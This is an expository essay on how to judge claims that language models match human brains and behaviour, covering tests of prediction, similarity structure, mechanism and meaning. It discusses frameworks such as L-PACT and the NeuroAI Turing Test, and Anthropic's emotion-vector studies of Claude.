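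In one sense, the meaning of a word is its place among other words, with "dog" close to "wolf" and far from "mortgage". Brain and behavioural matches are both direct evidence about meaning in this sense, because RSA compares such similarities and people can rate them. But brain results depend heavily on the method. In *Mapping meaning in the brain's language*, Brouwer (2025) notes that studies of word meaning have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because their methods make different assumptions about how the brain stores meaning. For example, some studies look only in regions chosen in advance, so they can't find a representation spread across the rest of the brain.

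A sentence also has a meaning that depends on how its words combine. Brouwer describes Discourse Representation Theory, which represents a sentence as a set of participants and a set of conditions on them. "The dog bit the man" has participants x and y and the conditions dog(x), man(y) and bit(x, y). Swapping the roles changes only the last condition, which becomes bit(y, x). A match is evidence about this kind of meaning only if the test depends on that condition, as it does in studies of role swaps.

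The timing of brain activity may also help. According to one theory that Brouwer helped develop, the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600, a later positive voltage that usually peaks 600–1,000 milliseconds after the word appears, reflects fitting that meaning into the sentence. An fMRI scan can't separate the two responses. If the theory is right, vectors that predicted only the N400 would be evidence about word meaning, and vectors that predicted the P600 would be better evidence about composition.

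Meaning can also be a matter of which inferences a sentence supports. Someone who understands "the dog bit the man" will infer that the man probably got hurt. Brouwer discusses Distributional Formal Semantics, which defines meaning relative to a set of possible situations. In a toy version with four situations, "the dog bit the man" is true in the first two, so its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). "The man got hurt" is also true in the third, where he fell off a ladder, so its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0). The man got hurt in every situation where the dog bit him, so the probability of the second sentence given the first is 1. The probability of the first given the second is only 2/3.

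Cosine similarity doesn't capture this difference, because it is 2/√6, or 0.82, whichever sentence comes first. RSA normally uses symmetric similarities like this one, so even a perfect RSA score wouldn't show that a model and the brain draw inferences in the same direction. Behavioural evidence is more direct, because researchers can ask people and models what follows from sentences that neither has seen. Brain recordings could add to it by showing whether people are surprised when a story contradicts something they should have inferred.

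Some philosophers think that meaning consists of such roles. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended a view of this kind in 2022, arguing that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. On their view, one can find out whether a language model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, comparing the relations among a model's internal states with those in the brain is relevant to meaning, although similarity is just one of the relations that matter.

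However, a shared inferential role may not require a shared mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald use an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. There may be no particular thing in their heads that is this belief, but it still helps to predict what they will say. If inferential roles are patterns like this, a person and a model could share them while having quite different internal states, and a low brain score would be only weak evidence that they don't.

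Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the two people sending messages along it. When the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

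A brain match can't settle whether a model's words refer to anything, because it compares the insides of two systems, and reference is a relation between a system and the world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point in the 1970s by imagining a distant planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. A person on Earth and a double on that planet could have the same brain activity when they say "water" and still be talking about different liquids. Behaviour is better evidence of reference. For example, a model connected to a camera might pick out dogs but not foxes in places it has never seen. Many current models train on images as well as text, so Bender and Koller's argument applies to them less directly than to the text-only models in most brain studies.

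### Disagreements that experiments can settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Nastase and colleagues expect grammar and word meaning to overlap throughout the language network, whereas Brouwer's theory assigns retrieval and composition to different hubs, in the temporal and frontal lobes. Recordings that are precise in time and place could decide between them. Researchers also disagree about whether language models use anything like rules. Nastase and colleagues say they don't, while Futrell and Mahowald think a network trained on text might have learned some of the structures that linguists describe. Researchers can test this by changing a suspected structure inside a model and checking whether its sentences change as the theory predicts.

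No experiment could settle some other disputes. A text-only model might group words as people do, keep track of who bit whom and draw the same inferences, all by steps that closely resemble the brain's. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, there would be good reason to say that the model means what people mean by "dog". On Bender and Koller's view, there would not, because nothing in its training connected the word with dogs. Both sides could agree about all the brain scans and the model's answers and still disagree about whether it represents meaning.

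## What evidence each kind of claim needs

Most claims about matches between models and people are narrow enough for evidence to refute, though no experiment can settle what "meaning" ought to refer to. Researchers have proposed three standards for deciding when a match shows more than successful prediction. The NeuroAI Turing Test requires a model to be as close to a brain as brains are to each other. *Only Brains Align with Brains* adds that a model should relate to the various brain regions as a real brain does. L-PACT requires each claim to pass four tests.

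### As close to a brain as another brain

A noise ceiling shows the highest score a model could reach, but not the score it needs to count as brain-like. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should differ from a person's brain no more than another person's brain does. A model of a whole person must also pass this comparison on behaviour.

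Researchers choose a measure, such as RSA or the score of an encoding model, correct it for noise, and compute it for every pair of people and for the model paired with each person. With ten people, this gives 45 brain-brain scores and 10 model-brain scores. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's scores aren't systematically worse.

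This rule makes it easier for a model to pass in a small study, because a test with little data rarely finds a significant difference. With three people, there are three model-brain scores and three brain-brain scores. Even if all the model-brain scores are lower, a two-sided rank test gives p = 0.10, so it can never reject a model at the usual 5% threshold. Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can make the test too lenient and recommend checking how brain-brain similarity changes as the dataset grows. Researchers could also agree in advance on the largest acceptable gap and require evidence that the model's gap is smaller. More data would then make it easier for a good model to pass.

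Like the noise ceiling, this standard gives a model credit for predicting any response that brains share, even a response to sentence length. Feather and colleagues defend such credit in their reply to the macaque study in which changing the background of a picture more than halved the networks' scores. They argue that this part of the monkey's brain encodes more than an object's category, so a network that responds to backgrounds may be the better model of it. This is a fair defence of the claim that the network matches the brain area, but it doesn't show that the two recognise objects in the same way.

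By their account, models have come close to the standard for parts of the visual system in monkeys and mice, but not for human hearing or language. They add that superhuman ability counts against a model, because its behaviour is then easy to tell from a person's. On that view, the largest current language models would fail the behavioural part of the test however well they predicted brain scans.

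### The pattern across regions

Two models can have the same score for one brain region and relate quite differently to the rest of the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* therefore measures how well one person's activity in a region such as V1, the first visual area of the cortex, matches another person's activity in every visual region. This gives V1 a characteristic list of scores. A model of V1 should produce a similar list, and the correlation between the two lists measures how similar they are. Here is an example with invented scores:

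| Compared with another person's | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's V1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Both models score 0.40 on V1. Model A's scores fall off across regions in exactly the same pattern as the brain's, so the correlation between the two lists is 1. The correlation for Model B is 0 because it matches the face area as well as it matches V1. A model that predicts every region equally well does not isolate what V1 does.

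The study applied this test to 47 vision models, using fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The brains' lists differed between regions but were very similar from person to person. No model's lists were as close to the brains' lists as different people's lists were to each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest ordinary scores, did poorly on this test in most regions. The best networks would have passed the simpler comparison, because with encoding models they had equalled or beaten the brain-brain score in almost every region.

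A correlation ignores the size of the scores, so Model A would still get a perfect 1 if all its scores were ten times smaller. The study therefore also requires a high ordinary score. It is less clear how well the test would work for language. Visual areas form a sequence from simple to complex features, which makes their lists distinctive. Areas of the language network respond more like one another, so their lists may be too similar to separate good models from bad ones.

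### Four gates at once

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, brings these ideas to language with a framework called L-PACT. It has four gates:

- **Predictive:** the model's vectors must predict held-out recordings better than simple features do, and better than the best of a set of severe controls. These include random vectors with the same autocorrelation, the model's own vectors shifted in time, and vectors for shuffled text.
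- **Relational:** the model's list of scores across recording sites must resemble the brain's list more than any control's does.
- **Mechanism-stripping:** removing one kind of information from the vectors, such as surprisal or the boundaries of phrases, must harm the prediction of matching brain responses more than others.
- **Reliability:** the model's advantage over the controls must reach a set fraction of the similarity between brain recordings.

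Each gate counts as 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. L-PACT multiplies the four values by two more, one for beating the severe controls and one for replicating across recordings. One failure makes the result 0, so a high predictive score can't make up for a missing mechanism.

Jia tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters: three from the GPT-2 family, one Pythia model and two Qwen models. The recordings came from three public datasets: Brain Treebank (patients with electrodes watching films), the 30-minute podcast that several studies above also used, and MEG-MASC (people listening to stories during MEG). None of the 146 final cases passed any of the four gates. Looser rules would have produced many successes. For example, the models beat the simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons.

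To show that the four gates can be passed, Jia ran positive controls, which are tests on data known to contain what is being tested for. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four gates. The tests on real brain recordings were more limited. On Brain Treebank, recordings from one session passed the relational and reliability checks when used in place of a model of another session. On the podcast, recordings from one patient failed the relational check in all nine summaries when used in place of a model of another patient.

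### Why no model passed

The 146 cases provide evidence closer to that of three experiments than of 146. MEG-MASC supplied 134 of the cases, which are different combinations of model, time window and type of information applied to the same recordings. After all the eligibility checks, each dataset contributed only one independent unit to the estimates of the models' advantage.

The rule that a claim must pass every gate also makes it easier to miss genuine matches. If a genuine match had an 80% chance of passing each of four independent gates, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. Jia accepts this loss of sensitivity to make strong claims hard to establish. But the rule can't explain why no case passed even a single gate.

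Comparing the model with the best control probably matters more. The predictive gate uses eight kinds of severe control. If all eight were worthless and had equally noisy scores, the best would still beat their average by about 1.4 standard deviations through luck, and the real model would have to beat that score. When Jia compared models with the average of the three strongest controls, 25 of the 414 predictive comparisons and 435 of the 2,304 relational ones passed their own stage, but still no case passed every stage. Some controls also contain real information about language. Text in the wrong order still has the right words, so a model that matched the brain through word meanings could fail to beat it. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb some of the genuine effect.

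The most serious problem is that the encoding models hardly worked. Only 35 of 138 correlations between predicted and recorded activity were above zero, when about half should be by chance. Other teams have predicted the same recordings successfully. Paris and Finn did so for the podcast and one film from Brain Treebank, using only electrodes where the real prediction was more accurate than versions with the brain activity shifted in time. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that training speech models on fMRI data improved their predictions for the podcast patients, who had not taken part in the fMRI recordings.

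The positive controls suggest why the results conflict. In Jia's processed version of the podcast data, none of 180 checks detected the brain's response to the start of a word or to the rate of speech. If the data don't show these responses, they are unlikely to show anything subtler about language. The relational gate's comparisons for language models all used MEG-MASC, but the control with brains in place of models used only the other two datasets, so nobody knows whether a human brain would have passed on MEG-MASC, where the models failed.

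The positive studies don't refute L-PACT's main argument either, because they tested prediction, not the stricter claims. Jia presents the result as a limit on what these data support, not as proof that models and brains are unrelated. The result would be more convincing if Jia first reproduced a published brain score with the same procedure and then showed the score disappearing as each control was added.

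### Tests for each kind of claim

The table sets out what would support or refute each of the four kinds of claim: prediction, similarity structure, mechanism and meaning. The rows for prediction and similarity structure mainly follow published proposals. The rows for mechanism and meaning synthesise the studies discussed in earlier sections, and no published standard covers them in this form.

| Claim | Controls | Decisive test | Result that would refute it | Origin |
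|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** what the model learned helps to predict data from people | Whole passages held out; length, position and word frequency; an untrained copy of the same size | The trained model improves predictions beyond all the controls, in most people | The controls predict just as well, in data precise enough to reveal a useful gain | Published: Jia's predictive gate, with controls from other studies |
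| **Similarity structure:** the model and people treat the same things as alike | Shared words, topic and length | On sentences that separate words from meaning, the model is as close to people as they are to each other, and its scores follow the brain's pattern across regions | People agree with each other on these sentences, but the model doesn't agree with them | Published: Feather and colleagues and *Only Brains Align with Brains*, combined with controlled sentences |
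| **Mechanism:** the model and people go through similar steps | Random disruptions of equal size; disruptions of unrelated functions | Disrupting corresponding parts of the model and the brain causes the same selective errors | The errors differ, or random disruptions cause the same ones | Synthesis: extends Jia's stripping gate to the model's output and the brain |
| **Meaning:** the model's state means what people mean | New words, languages and pictures; misleading surface cues | The same state tracks who did what, supports the right inferences and picks out the right things in the world | The state follows the wording when the wording and the event come apart | Synthesis: the test depends on the definition of meaning |

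A negative result counts against a claim only if the experiment could have produced a positive one, so every row also needs a positive control. For similarity structure, the control could use one person's brain data in place of the model's. For mechanism, it could use a second copy of the model, trained from a different random start, which should make the same errors as the first when researchers disrupt the same function.

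### A high brain score for a new model

Suppose a laboratory reports that a model reaches 95% of the noise ceiling on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.20, the model's raw correlation is 0.19, so it explains about 3.6% of the variation in the recordings.

The test in the row for prediction is how much the model adds to simple features. Suppose length, position and word frequency explain 3.0% by themselves and 4.0% together with the model, so the model adds 1.0 percentage point. Adding an untrained copy to the same simple features brings the total to 3.7%, so what the model learned adds only 0.3 points. If that gain appears in most listeners, the claim still holds, but the 95% figure mostly reflects things other than what the model learned. This outcome is realistic. On the electrode recordings of eight-word sentences, Feghhi and colleagues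 found that a word's position alone predicted brain activity about 91% as well as GPT2-XL did.

The story recordings are a poor test of the claim about similarity structure because the sentences in a story differ in many ways at once. The laboratory would need new recordings with role-swapped sentences. If the similarities correlated at 0.10 between one person and another but at −0.04 between the model and a person, the claim would fail for information about who did what to whom, even if the model did very well over all pairs of sentences. If the model instead reached 0.09, and there were enough people in the study to rule out a large gap, the next step would be to compare its pattern of scores across regions.

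Neither result would provide much evidence about mechanism. The weights are public, so the laboratory could run the model's half of the disruption experiment described earlier, but it would still need comparable error data from people. Until someone has completed both halves, the laboratory can say that its model predicts brain activity slightly better than simpler features do, but not that the model understands stories as listeners do.

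### A feature labelled "afraid"

Anthropic's "afraid" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already undergone some of these tests. The emotion vectors' fit with human ratings supports only a claim about prediction, and Anthropic expected that a simple embedding of the stories, or of the emotion words alone, might show a similar structure. Better evidence comes from prompts that never name the emotion, such as a message from someone whose home is being broken into while their phone is almost dead. The Tylenol test described earlier is better still, because its prompts differ only in a number. Supporting the claim about similarity structure would require people to rate whole situations like these.

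Two further tests examined how emotion words combine with the rest of a sentence. When a user mentioned a feeling, the matching vector became active in early layers whether the user said they had the feeling or not. In late layers, it stayed active for "feeling" but dropped almost to zero for "not feeling". In the other test, 16 texts gave two people different emotions and later mentioned each person again. At each mention, later layers activated the vector for that person's emotion. Averaged word vectors couldn't track which emotion belonged to which person, so this result meets part of the requirement for a claim about meaning.

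Researchers have so far tested claims that models and humans share a mechanism only on the model side. Anthropic had Claude choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Against an equally rated alternative, an activity would go from being chosen half the time to about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how each vector had tracked Claude's preferences beforehand, so it depended on the emotion and wasn't just general disruption.

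Labelling a model's representation "fear" overstates its similarity to human fear. A person's fear outlasts the sentence that caused it. Anthropic looked for a lasting state of this kind in Claude by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. Claude may work without a lasting state, because its attention heads can retrieve information from earlier text whenever the emotion becomes relevant. That mechanism would differ from the racing heart and narrowed focus of a frightened person.

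A defensible label would therefore be something like "tracks fear in the current text and influences the response accordingly". Wu and colleagues' title, *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, goes well beyond this. Their evidence is predicted word ratings and steered text, which supports a claim about prediction but only the half of a claim about mechanism that concerns the model.

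### Scarce recordings and overlapping controls

Good brain data require many hours of recording from each of a few people. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) used fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. They heard one test story ten times, so that their responses could be averaged to reduce noise. If a story determines 10% of the variance in a voxel's response to a single hearing, averaging ten hearings divides the noise variance by ten and raises the story's share to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.09), or 53%. But nine more hearings take as much scanner time as nine new stories of the same length. Role-swapped sentences are an even less efficient use of scanner time, because the data help answer one question and are of little use for others.

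Electrode recordings are even scarcer, so laboratories share the few datasets that exist. Paris and Finn, Jia, and both papers on fine-tuning and abstraction use the same nine patients and the same podcast, as do several studies from earlier sections. When these studies agree, they don't replicate one another in the usual sense, because a peculiarity of that podcast could affect them all.

Researchers also need more data when they add controls, because the controls overlap with the feature of interest. If the controls together predict a share s of the variation in a feature, the variance of the estimate of that feature's effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). At s = 0.9, researchers need roughly ten times as much data for the same precision. Paris and Finn found that, in all three of their datasets, the directions that best predicted brain activity made both a word's position in its sentence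 and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word easier to decode. Those two properties probably vary together in natural speech, and researchers could separate them by using new sentences in which they vary independently, but not by adding more controls.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, makes it harder to pick from dozens of layers, several measures and many sets of controls based on which gives the best result. If a team tries 20 independent analyses of a match that doesn't exist, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold. A useful plan would name the layer or the rule for choosing it, the controls, the positive control that must succeed first, and the result that would make the team give up the claim. The role-swap study shows that this is practical, since it registered the expected order of its models in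 advance. Preregistration doesn't improve a bad test, however, so a team that registers shuffled splits still has a flawed test even if it follows its plan.

### Models that outsiders can't examine

Nearly all of these tests need a model's internal vectors, which the companies that build the strongest closed models don't give to outside researchers. Anthropic could steer Claude because it owns the model, but others who wanted to check the emotion vectors had to use models with public weights. For instance, the replication project *Gemotions* generated 171,000 stories and repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma4-31B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Such work can show that the finding isn't unique to Claude, but it can't reveal an error in the measurements made on Claude.

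Outsiders can test a closed model on role swaps or reworded inferences by collecting its answers. This behavioural evidence can refute a claim about the model's competence, but it can't show whether the model's internal vectors resemble brain activity. Claims about the internal workings of closed models therefore depend either on the developer's own reports or on the assumption that smaller open models work the same way.

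Developers could narrow this gap without releasing weights. RSA needs only the similarities between a model's vectors. For the 108 sentences of the role-swap study, that is 5,778 numbers per layer, and nobody could rebuild the model from them. A developer could run an agreed set of sentences through its model and publish the similarities, and anyone with the brain recordings could compute the match. Testing a mechanism would require more trust, because the developer would have to run disruptions that outsiders designed and report every result, including failures.
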